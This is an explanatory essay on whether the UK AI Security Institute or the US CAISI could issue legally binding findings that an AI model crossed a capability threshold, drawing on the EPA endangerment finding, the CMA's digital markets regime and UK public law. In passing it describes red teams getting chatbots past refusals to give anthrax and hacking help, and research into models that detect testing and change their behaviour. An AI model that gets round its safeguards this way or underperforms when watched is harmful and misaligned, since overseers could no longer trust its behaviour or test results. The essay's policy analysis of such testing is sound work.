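# Can the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation Issue Binding Findings?

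## The UK and US institutes and the thresholds they test for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are government offices that test the most capable AI models. They look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, often before a model is released to the public. No Act of Parliament or Congress created either office, and AI developers cooperate with them voluntarily. This raises the question of what would follow legally if either office announced a finding, meaning an official conclusion of fact, that a model had crossed a dangerous level of ability.

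### Origins and names

Both offices date from November 2023. Earlier that year Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. They told him that AI abilities were accelerating, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted in May 2026. His government also set up a taskforce on advanced AI that year, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. At a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in November, Sunak announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would succeed the taskforce. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused its work more on crime and national security.

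In the United States, President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI assigned a list of AI testing tasks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Within days, the department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to carry them out. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, but the institute remained. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

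The US center changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The likely cause is an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By the next day, NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017, carried the new term. The order kept the government's existing definition of AI, so a technology can now take the label without demonstrating any new ability, as Space.com noted in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. The new term in an official name is therefore not evidence that anyone has found a superintelligent model.

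AISI kept its name in 2026 but changed departments. It had belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, broke up that month. The UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026) states that AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office", the department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet, but gives no date for the move. In September, the Cabinet Office announced a change in AISI's leadership in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's website still placed the institute inside DSIT at the start of December, but the page was probably out of date, since the government has handed DSIT's functions to other departments. AISI therefore most likely sat in the Cabinet Office in December 2026.

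### Staff, money and output

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, put AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. If both figures are right, CAISI had about 30 people.

Published comparisons of the two institutes' funding differ because they count different money. In November the Associated Press gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. Transformer had earlier put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, because it counted about $15 million for CAISI that year: the $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology. Both ratios imply that AISI receives between $80 million and $90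 million a year, so the £360 million (about $480 million) that the New York Times gave as its government backing must cover several years.

On 24 October 2026, ahead of its annual Budget, the British government pledged an additional £120 million for AISI, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. That is about $160 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times report, or sixteen times CAISI's regular annual allocation. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) repeated the one-eighth comparison on 30 November and may not yet have counted the new money. Ministers have also spoken of £500 million in the same Budget, but that sum covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as AI testing.

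Despite limited resources, CAISI reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that their developers had not released. AISI's work is easier to see from outside. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This is limited evidence of what each institute found, because the documents include only what the companies chose to publish and some of CAISI's testing takes place in classified settings.

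CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. As of 8 November, the center still had no permanent head.

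### How an evaluation runs

Developers give the institutes access to models for evaluation under voluntary testing agreements. In May 2026, CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, allowing government staff to test models before and after release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't see from a refusal what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

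AISI's researchers receive no information about how the companies train and build their leading models. In 2026 the Trump administration also blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, the most advanced systems. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that AISI had resumed its testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

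The staff then test the model. In one type of test, they give it a hard task and record how far it gets. For example, AISI has a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster.

Another type of test examines a model's safeguards. A "red team" plays the attacker and tries to make the model do what its developer has trained it to refuse. The New York Times reporter watched AISI's red team ask a chatbot for help in making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first but complied after the team sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model to give hacking advice.

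Task tests matter most for a claim that a model has reached a certain level of ability, because a model with strong safeguards can still have a dangerous ability. However, these tests understate what a model can do if it performs worse in them than it would elsewhere. AISI is studying whether models can tell that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

The results then go to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that the companies try to fix the problems and report back. In the US, experts from other agencies may join the testing, and they give regular feedback through a taskforce that CAISI convenes. The developer decides what to change, since neither office can order it to do anything.

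Neither institute has to publish its results. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, which Anthropic had withheld from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks. AISI shares much of its other research only with certain government agencies and companies. CAISI also published assessments until the administration stopped it in June 2026, according to Transformer, whose sources said that testing continued. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. AISI is therefore more likely than CAISI to announce publicly that a model has crossed a threshold, since CAISI's result might stay inside the government.

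### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a precaution or decision is meant to follow. It has to specify what testers will measure and what the cutoff is. Testers can measure an ability without a cutoff, but the result is then only a score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes all 32 steps of the simulated network attack in four attempts out of ten, that each success takes six hours, and that nobody is defending the network. Whether the model has "crossed the cyber threshold" depends on which threshold someone had set beforehand.

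| Possible line | Verdict on the same result |
|---|---|
| The model completes the attack at least once | Crossed |
| The model completes the attack in most attempts | Not crossed |
| A successful attack takes less than a skilled human's 20 hours | Crossed |
| The model succeeds against a network that people are actively defending | Unknown, because the test had no defenders |

Choosing among these thresholds is a policy decision about how much risk to accept and how early to act, and science alone cannot settle it. The US government has made one such choice for cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created the designation "covered frontier model" for models that pass a classified threshold.

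The line is harder to draw for AI research automation, the point at which a model does the work of an AI researcher. Such a model would design experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. Officials worry about this ability because each model could build a stronger successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines.

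AISI's directors gave several figures on AI companies' use of AI in research in a letter to the prime minister, which the government published on 30 November 2026 and Inc. Russia (2026) summarised. At Anthropic, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities, tried to estimate the effect on the pace of progress in a report that Anthropic commissioned. By Salvaggio's account, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty.

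These figures measure different things, and none of them sets a threshold. By August, Anthropic had crossed a threshold of "AI does most of the work on a quarter of research tasks", but not one of "AI develops new models without people", since it had recorded no fully autonomous process of that kind. The evidence also comes largely from the companies. AISI can run a cyber test on its own computers, but it depends on Anthropic to disclose the share of research that Claude does inside the company. Anthropic removed from METR's published report the evidence that METR had found most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors.

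Suppose AISI or CAISI announces that a new model, "Model X", can carry out week-long AI research projects unaided and has crossed a threshold. The first part is a factual claim that could be checked by looking at which projects the testers chose, how they determined that a project takes a skilled person a week, how often Model X succeeded, and how much help still counted as "unaided". The second part depends on someone having set the threshold. It would be the developer's if it came from the company's own safety rules, or a government's if a government had adopted it. If nobody had set one, the word "threshold" would only add emphasis to the first claim.

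The closest real event so far to the case of Model X is the November letter from AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. It falls well short of that case because it judges where the whole field is heading. The directors wrote that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, and they allowed that shortages of computing power and training data could slow the field down. Burnham was less guarded and told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a "tipping point".

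Developers still mostly decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable in their products, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. AISI intends to propose draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and risk management. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), promised details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

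## What makes an official finding binding

A binding finding changes someone's legal rights or duties without a further decision. If an AISI finding about a model were binding, the developer might have to delay the model's release, or lose the right to sell it abroad, as soon as AISI issued the finding. If a minister or regulator first had to decide what to do, that decision would be the binding one, and the finding would only be a reason for it.

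A finding can be official, expert, influential or correct without being binding. AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos were official, because a government body published them, but they placed no legal duty on Anthropic. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research was expert but not official. AISI's red-team reports are influential, but developers decide what to fix. AISI could also be right about a model without anyone having to act on its finding. If a regulator with legal powers was wrong about a company, the company would still have to comply until a court overturned the decision.

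Findings also differ from standards and recommendations. A standard sets out how to measure something or where to draw a line, without reaching a conclusion about any particular model. It might define a week-long research project and require success in at least half of attempts. A finding might be that Model X succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. A recommendation is advice about what to do next, such as delaying Model X's release.

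The recipient of an official recommendation can usually decline it. An inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, recommended formal investigations of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses. According to *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), by the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA announced in March 2026 that it would discuss voluntary steps with the two firms instead, while keeping a full investigation under review.

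### Five kinds of legal effect

Suppose AISI announces its finding on a Monday and the developer plans to release Model X that Friday. The finding could have legal effect in five ways, and what the developer can lawfully do on Friday depends on which one applies.

A finding can change duties directly if the body that makes it can also issue orders. AISI does not have that power. If it did, it could state in one notice that Model X had crossed the threshold and that the developer must not release it. A Friday release would then be unlawful. The CMA has a similar power under the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a competition law aimed at the largest technology firms. Once it finds that a firm has broken a rule it set for that firm, it can order the firm to stop and to address the damage. Strictly, the order creates the new duty and the finding entitles the CMA to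 make the order, but nobody outside the CMA has to decide anything.

A statute can also attach duties to a finding in advance. For example, Parliament could require developers to wait 90 days before releasing any model that AISI has found able to automate AI research. AISI would decide only whether a model met that condition. If it found that one did, releasing the model during the waiting period would be illegal even if AISI never ordered the developer to wait.

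The finding might instead persuade another authority, such as a British minister or the US Commerce Department, to use its own power. The developer could lawfully release Model X on Friday unless that authority had acted by then. The authority would need a power that covered the situation, and it could decline to use it or disagree with AISI about Model X. The finding would not be binding, though it might be the main reason the developer ended up with a new duty.

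Contracts and company policies can give a finding force without any government power. If the developer had promised a customer by contract not to release a model that AISI placed above the threshold, a Friday release would break that contract. The finding would meet the definition because it would automatically change the developer's duties, but normally only the customer could enforce those duties. A promise in the developer's safety policy is weaker, because the company can usually rewrite the policy before Friday.

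Finally, a finding can be used as evidence in court. The developer could release Model X on Friday, but if someone used it to cause harm a year later, the victim could sue and produce AISI's announcement to show that the developer knew of the danger. The court would weigh the announcement against other evidence, such as the developer's own tests, and could reject it. A statute can give a finding more weight. Under the 2024 Act, once a firm can no longer challenge a CMA decision that it broke a rule, courts must accept that decision, so the firm cannot dispute the breach when a customer sues for damages.

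### The US endangerment finding

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) finding that greenhouse gases endanger people is one of the best-known findings with legal duties attached. Section 202 of the Clean Air Act requires the agency to limit a pollutant from new vehicles if it judges that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that it can reasonably expect to endanger public health or welfare. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. It directed the agency to determine from the science whether they met the endangerment test, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. In December 2009 the EPA concluded that six gases did.

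The finding required the EPA to write emission limits for cars, and carmakers had to comply only with the limits the agency then issued, starting with model year 2012. The finding was therefore binding on the EPA but not on carmakers, although the carmakers' duties could not exist without it. The EPA's fact sheet, *Final Rule* (2026), describes the finding as the basis for all its greenhouse-gas regulations for new vehicles and engines.

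The Trump administration used that dependence to remove the limits all at once. On 12 February 2026 the EPA finalised a rule repealing both the finding and every federal greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles, effective 20 April, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Pulls Trigger on Greenhouse Gas Regulatory Rollbacks* (2026). The repeal also ended manufacturers' federal duties to measure, report and certify these emissions, as the law firm Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* explains. Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* lists duties that survived because they had a different legal basis, including fuel-economy rules and greenhouse-gas limits on stationary sources such as power plants.

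The EPA's case for repeal was mainly legal rather than scientific. It argued that section 202 does not authorise vehicle standards aimed at global climate change. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a post on an American law blog, argued that the Supreme Court had rejected that reading in 2007 and rarely reopens its interpretations of statutes. The criticism is notable because the post's author had drafted a brief defending the same reading as the EPA. However, all five justices in the 2007 majority have since left the court and three of the dissenters remain. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, quoted a Harvard law professor who thinks the administration hopes to find five votes.

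Seventeen health and environmental organisations challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit on 18 February, and a coalition that included 24 states filed another challenge on 19 March. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for written arguments on the main legal questions, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. A lawyer at Earthjustice, an environmental legal group, told Nilsen that the litigation would take a few years. The repeal applies in the meantime unless a court suspends it.

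### Strategic market status in the UK

Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to designate a firm as having strategic market status (SMS), which subjects it to rules that its smaller competitors do not face. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA must conclude that the firm has "substantial and entrenched market power" in a digital activity linked to the UK, looking at least five years ahead. It must also find that the firm has a "position of strategic significance", for example because many other businesses depend on its service. The firm's turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

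The procedure is strict. The CMA opened its investigation of Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and had nine months to decide. According to its case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, it published a proposed decision in June, consulted the public, and scheduled time for Google to present its case orally. The page also names the five members of the committee responsible. The CMA designated Google on 10 October, three days before the deadline. If it had missed the deadline, the Act would have treated the investigation as ending without a designation.

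Designation lasts five years. When the CMA (2025) announced Google's designation, it said that this was "not a finding of wrongdoing" and introduced no immediate requirements. That is true of how Google runs its search service, but one duty does follow from the status alone. A designated firm must tell the CMA about certain share purchases and other deals worth at least £25 million before they take place, then wait five working days after the CMA accepts the report. To this extent the designation is binding in the strict sense, because Parliament had already attached this duty to the status.

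The CMA had to make further decisions to set the rules for Google's search service. ABC Money's *CMA analyses feedback on proposed Google search user choice requirement* (2026) reports that the CMA imposed its first conduct requirement, on Google's treatment of publishers, on 3 June 2026, almost eight months after the designation. The CMA added requirements on fair ranking and data portability on 17 June and was still considering one on user choice in November. A firm that breaks such a requirement can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and people who lose money because of the breach can sue.

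In October 2026 the CMA provisionally concluded, in a 179-page proposed decision, that Microsoft met all the tests in business software, according to The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026). Those conclusions are official, expert and detailed, but they impose no duties on Microsoft under the regime unless the CMA confirms them. The CMA must make its final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

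A firm can challenge its designation in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. The tribunal applies judicial review principles, so it examines whether the CMA acted lawfully and does not decide afresh whether the firm has market power. Henderson Chambers (2025), a set of barristers, contrasted this with CMA findings that a firm has abused a dominant position, which the tribunal can reconsider on their merits. Under section 103 of the Act, a challenge does not suspend the designation unless the tribunal orders otherwise, so a mistaken designation can bind a firm during the case.

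### What both findings needed

The two regimes share five parts. An announcement about Model X under the institutes' current arrangements would have few of them.

| Part | Endangerment finding | SMS designation | Model X announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | The EPA, under the Clean Air Act | The CMA, under the 2024 Act | AISI or CAISI, which no statute created |
| Legal test | Contributes to pollution that may endanger health or welfare | Market power, strategic significance, turnover and a UK link | None, unless a government has adopted a threshold |
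| Procedure | Scientific review, published proposal, public comment | Notice, consultation, nine-month limit, published reasons | Voluntary testing, with no duty to consult or publish |
| Stated consequence | The EPA must set emission limits | Duty to report deals; the CMA may impose conduct requirements | None |
| Route of appeal | Federal appeals court | Competition Appeal Tribunal, then a higher court on points of law | No dedicated route |

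A finding is binding because of its stated consequence. Without one, AISI could consult the developer, publish its reasons and let an independent panel check its work, and the developer would still be free to release Model X on Friday. The other parts limit the power of whoever makes the finding. Without a clear legal test, for instance, a developer could not tell in advance whether its model would count as "able to automate AI research", and a court would have little to check the finding against.

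The finding also has to identify what it covers. The CMA's designation of Google includes the AI Overviews and AI Mode features of its search engine but not its Gemini assistant. If a law attached duties only to the version of Model X that AISI had tested, the developer could release a slightly updated version and argue that the finding did not apply.

Speed is another problem with copying either regime. Nine months may be reasonable for the CMA to judge a market position that it expects to last five years, but AI research automation has moved faster, as the jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's research work during 2026 suggests. The developer of Model X might replace it before a nine-month investigation ended.

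## What the UK AI Security Institute can lawfully decide

AISI could announce that Model X had crossed a threshold, but under the law at the start of December 2026, this would not impose any duty on the developer. This is because AISI is part of a government department, and the law limits what British ministers can do without an Act of Parliament.

### An office inside a department

AISI has no legal personality, so it cannot hold powers, own property or go to court in its own right. The CMA has legal personality because Parliament created it as a corporate body in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 and gave it powers of its own. AISI describes itself as "a research organisation within" its department on the web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter. Ministers can therefore change it by announcement. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote "I am renaming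 our AI Safety Institute" in a statement on the UK Parliament website. Burnham announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in much the same way.

*Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) established that a decision a responsible official takes for a minister is legally the minister's own. An official had requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company objected that the minister had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal held that officials can decide for ministers because ministers have too much business to decide everything in person, and that the minister answers to Parliament for those decisions.

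Under the Carltona principle, an announcement about Model X by AISI's directors would legally be an act of the minister in charge of AISI. But an official acting for a minister has only the minister's powers. The official in the Carltona case could take the factory because wartime regulations allowed the Commissioners to requisition property. Parliament has passed no comparable law that lets AISI's minister stop the release of an AI model for crossing a capability threshold.

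If Parliament gave a minister the power to issue binding findings, AISI's staff could probably use it on the minister's behalf, even if the Act never mentioned AISI. They could not do so if the Act required the minister to decide in person, which is how the Supreme Court read a Northern Irish detention power in *R v Adams* (2020).

### What ministers can do without an Act

Ministers can do some things without a statute. In 1945 Sir Granville Ram, the government's senior legislative drafter, advised in a memorandum that a minister may generally do what an ordinary person may do, unless an Act forbids it. Departments have relied on that advice to hire staff, buy goods and publish information, with money that Parliament approves each year. The House of Lords Constitution Committee objected in 2013 to calling this the "Ram doctrine", partly because public law restricts ministers in ways it does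 not restrict private people, for example by requiring them to act rationally and fairly.

The Supreme Court considered these powers in a 2013 case about New London College, which had lost its Home Office licence to sponsor foreign students. The court rejected the college's argument that the licensing rules were unlawful because the Home Office had put them in guidance that Parliament had not approved. Lord Sumption accepted that the government has some administrative powers that do not come from statute, although he found the authority for student licensing in immigration legislation. Lord Carnwath was more doubtful about the non-statutory powers. Lord Sumption also said that a minister without specific statutory authority cannot adopt measures that are coercive or infringe other people's legal rights, a limit that matters for AISI.

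Losing the licence hurt the college because foreign students needed a licensed sponsor to get a visa. The developer of Model X needs no licence or clearance from AISI to release a model, so AISI has nothing equivalent to revoke.

The rule against coercion is much older than the New London College case. James I had tried to use royal proclamations to restrict new building in London and the making of starch from wheat. In the *Case of Proclamations* (1611), Sir Edward Coke and other senior judges concluded that the king could not create a new offence by proclamation. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the king's messengers had searched a writer's house and taken his papers on a warrant from the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state. The court found no law that authorised the search, so it was a trespass. It also rejected the argument that the needs of the state could justify the search.

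Under *Entick*, a model's danger, however great, would not authorise AISI to issue an order. It might be a good reason for Parliament to create a power, but it does not give ministers one. The Crown retains a few coercive powers that predate modern statutes, such as taking or destroying property to defend the country in wartime, but courts won't add to them. Lord Justice Diplock remarked in a 1964 tax case involving the BBC that it was "350 years and a civil war too late" for courts to do so.

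AISI's work fits within these limits. It can test a model with the developer's agreement, as METR can. It can publish what it learns unless it has promised to keep the results confidential, advise ministers, fund outside researchers and arrange contracts in the government's name. Some of this work may also have a statutory basis, since section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 lets the government spend money on scientific research and on spreading the results. That section places no duties on AI developers.

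AISI's official status gives it no right to access a developer's computers. Unauthorised access is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and AISI has no exemption for safety testing. It can test open-weight models more freely, because their developers have published the files needed to run them and AISI can download these and use its own machines. It therefore depends most on developers' permission for unreleased models, where an early warning would be most useful.

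The interruption in AISI's access in autumn 2026 showed the effect of this dependence. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the interruption lasted 17 days and traces it to a White House request to developers. British law did not require the developers to refuse the request. Anthropic also decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, according to a September article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site. The two events may be connected.

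### The day after an announcement

If AISI announced its finding on the Monday before Model X's planned Friday release, the developer's legal duties would not change, whatever AISI did next.

| AISI's possible step on Tuesday | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Publish its test methods and results | Lawful, unless AISI has promised confidentiality |
| Ask the developer to postpone the release | Lawful, but the developer may refuse |
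| Demand a newer version for further tests | AISI can ask but cannot insist |
| Send a notice ordering a pause | The notice has no legal force, and ignoring it is not an offence |
| Put Model X on a public list of "high-risk models" | AISI can publish an accurate list, but the label restricts nobody |
| Advise ministers to intervene | Lawful, but nothing changes for the developer until someone uses a legal power |

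The government could act as a customer, though. AISI's new department, the Cabinet Office, now leads AI adoption across the civil service, according to the UK government fact sheet on the July reorganisation, so it could tell officials in other departments not to use Model X. Any private company can make the same choice about its software. The government would still have to honour its contracts and follow procurement law. The developer might lose a large customer but could still release Model X to everyone else on Friday.

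Burnham's response to AISI's November letter shows the difference between directing the government and directing a company. In the letter, AISI's directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report, adds that the directors noted warnings from other authorities and AI companies that the technology may already be crossing safety thresholds. If that second-hand account is right, the directors passed on other people's concerns about thresholds without making a finding about any one model.

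LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that the prime minister read passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees, and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Prime Minister's Office said he also ordered an urgent investigation into a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He could only make requests of AI companies. He questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their research, asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them independent evaluations by AISI.

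### Whether a finding binds ministers

A minister could disagree with AISI's report on Model X. No general rule requires ministers to accept their officials' advice, and under the Carltona principle AISI's announcement is legally an act of the minister's own department. But when ministers use a legal power, courts require them to consider relevant information, which can include an AISI finding.

The leading case is *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). A newly elected council had abandoned its predecessor's plan to end selection in local schools. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan, using a power that applied only if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information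 he needed to answer it.

Suppose a minister had the power to block a foreign takeover of Model X's developer on national security grounds. AISI's finding would be obviously relevant, and a minister who refused to look at it would risk losing in court. A minister who read the report, asked AISI how reliable its tests were, and then approved the takeover for stated reasons would probably be safe. Courts let the minister decide how much weight to give the evidence, and they accept the minister's choice of inquiries unless no reasonable minister could have thought them sufficient. The Tameside duty governs how a minister decides and seldom determines the result. It also gives ministers no new powers, so it would not help a minister who had no statutory power to stop Friday's release.

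AISI also has to get its finding to the person making the decision. An official's decision counts as the minister's, but the minister is not automatically treated as knowing what the official knows. The Court of Appeal made this distinction in 2005, in a case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. If AISI had completed its tests of Model X but nobody had briefed the minister on the results, a court would ask whether the minister was legally obliged to consider them.

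A finding by the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints that government departments have treated people badly, has more force than one by the Institute. In 2006 the Ombudsman found that official information had misled people about how safe their workplace pensions were. The work and pensions secretary rejected the finding, and pension scheme members took him to court. In *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a minister may reject the Ombudsman's findings but needs cogent reasons, beyond a reasonable preference for the department's own view. It held that the secretary of state lacked such reasons for rejecting the finding about misleading information.

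The Court of Appeal based this rule on the Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967, under which the Ombudsman is independent of ministers, can compel witnesses and documents, and reports to Parliament. AISI has none of these features. Its staff work for the government, it receives only the evidence that companies choose to provide, and no Act sets out how it should investigate. So if a minister rejected its finding on Model X, a court would probably apply the ordinary test of whether the decision was rational. The technical quality of AISI's work would still matter, because a minister with no contrary evidence would find it hard to justify dismissing careful experiments.

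Parliament can also impose a weaker requirement than the one in *Bradley*. Ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change a drug's legal classification, but they may reject its advice. They did so in 2009, when they moved cannabis to a more serious class. A similar law for AISI would require ministers to consult it but leave the final decision to them.

Ministers could give AISI's findings more force against themselves by publishing a policy, without an Act of Parliament. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Lumba* (2011), a case about immigration detention, that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has good reason not to. If the Cabinet Office promised that departments would stop using any model that AISI placed above a stated threshold, the government would need a good reason to keep using Model X after Monday's announcement. The promise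 would bind only the government, not other customers. The government would first have to choose a threshold, and in November 2026 MPs listed missing risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in UK safeguards.

Human rights law might also require ministers to respond to a finding about an immediate threat to life. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people in nearby homes. Experts had warned the authorities about the danger two years earlier. The court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to take the necessary steps. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British public authorities to respect the same right.

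A British court would probably hesitate to extend that reasoning to AI research automation, because the causal chain from Model X's research ability to anyone's death is long and disputed. A finding that a model had given usable instructions for a biological weapon would fit that reasoning better. Even then, ministers would have wide discretion over how to respond, and the duty would fall on the state, not directly on the developer.

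### Developers that already act on AISI's findings

The legal limits on AISI arguably matter little, because it already works much like a regulator. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and companies try to fix what its red team reports. If a company fixes every fault AISI reports, an order could add little.

Developers usually want to know how an attacker could defeat their safeguards, and fixing these faults may cost little compared with a public failure. Acting on a finding about Model X's research ability would be more expensive. There may be no patch, because customers might want to buy the same ability that makes the model dangerous, and the obvious precaution would be to delay the release or restrict access. The developer's interests could then conflict with AISI's advice, and AISI could not make the developer comply.

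A possible example came up in the House of Lords on 16 June 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a record of the exchange, quotes a peer who claimed that, before the public launch of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, AISI had found ways around their safeguards. The peer said some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and complained that Anthropic had released "the model" anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. This is weaker evidence than an AISI report would be, since Anthropic might have reduced the risk before release or judged the remaining risk acceptable. But Anthropic was legally free to make that judgement even if AISI disagreed.

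The possibility of future legislation gives AISI some extra influence. Narayan told Reuters in August that the government would look at regulation if that became the right way to secure pre-release testing, as ITPro's *Reports* recounted. A developer that wants to avoid a compulsory scheme therefore has a reason to cooperate with the voluntary one. That incentive can disappear quickly when a more powerful government asks for something else, as the 17 days without access showed. If ministers threatened a developer with unrelated penalties to make it follow AISI's advice, they would risk breaking the rule against coercion without statutory authority, and a court could intervene.

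### How ministers and MPs describe AISI's powers

Ministers have described AISI as a source of knowledge and have not claimed that it can give orders. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written answer of March 2026 in which Narayan wrote that the government had set it up "to deepen our understanding of frontier AI risks". Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* quotes a speaker in a January Lords debate, apparently the minister, as saying that AISI "publishes findings so that we can all take account of them". That is close to the legal position in *Tameside*, where relevant information must be considered but does not decide the outcome. AISI describes its work as scientific research into serious AI risks and testing and developing ways to reduce them.

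In May 2026, an MP suggested that voluntary commitments through AISI were insufficient. The minister answered that existing regulations already applied to AI where people use it, and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government new powers over chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. Neither those regulations nor the Act gives AISI any power over an unreleased model. By September, the government had also rejected proposals for a "kill switch" to shut down an AI model in an emergency, according to the Mondaq article.

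Narayan used stronger language in October. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that he told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, and promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Ignoring his instruction not to release a system would not in itself break any law. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, pointed out that the accompanying plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers.

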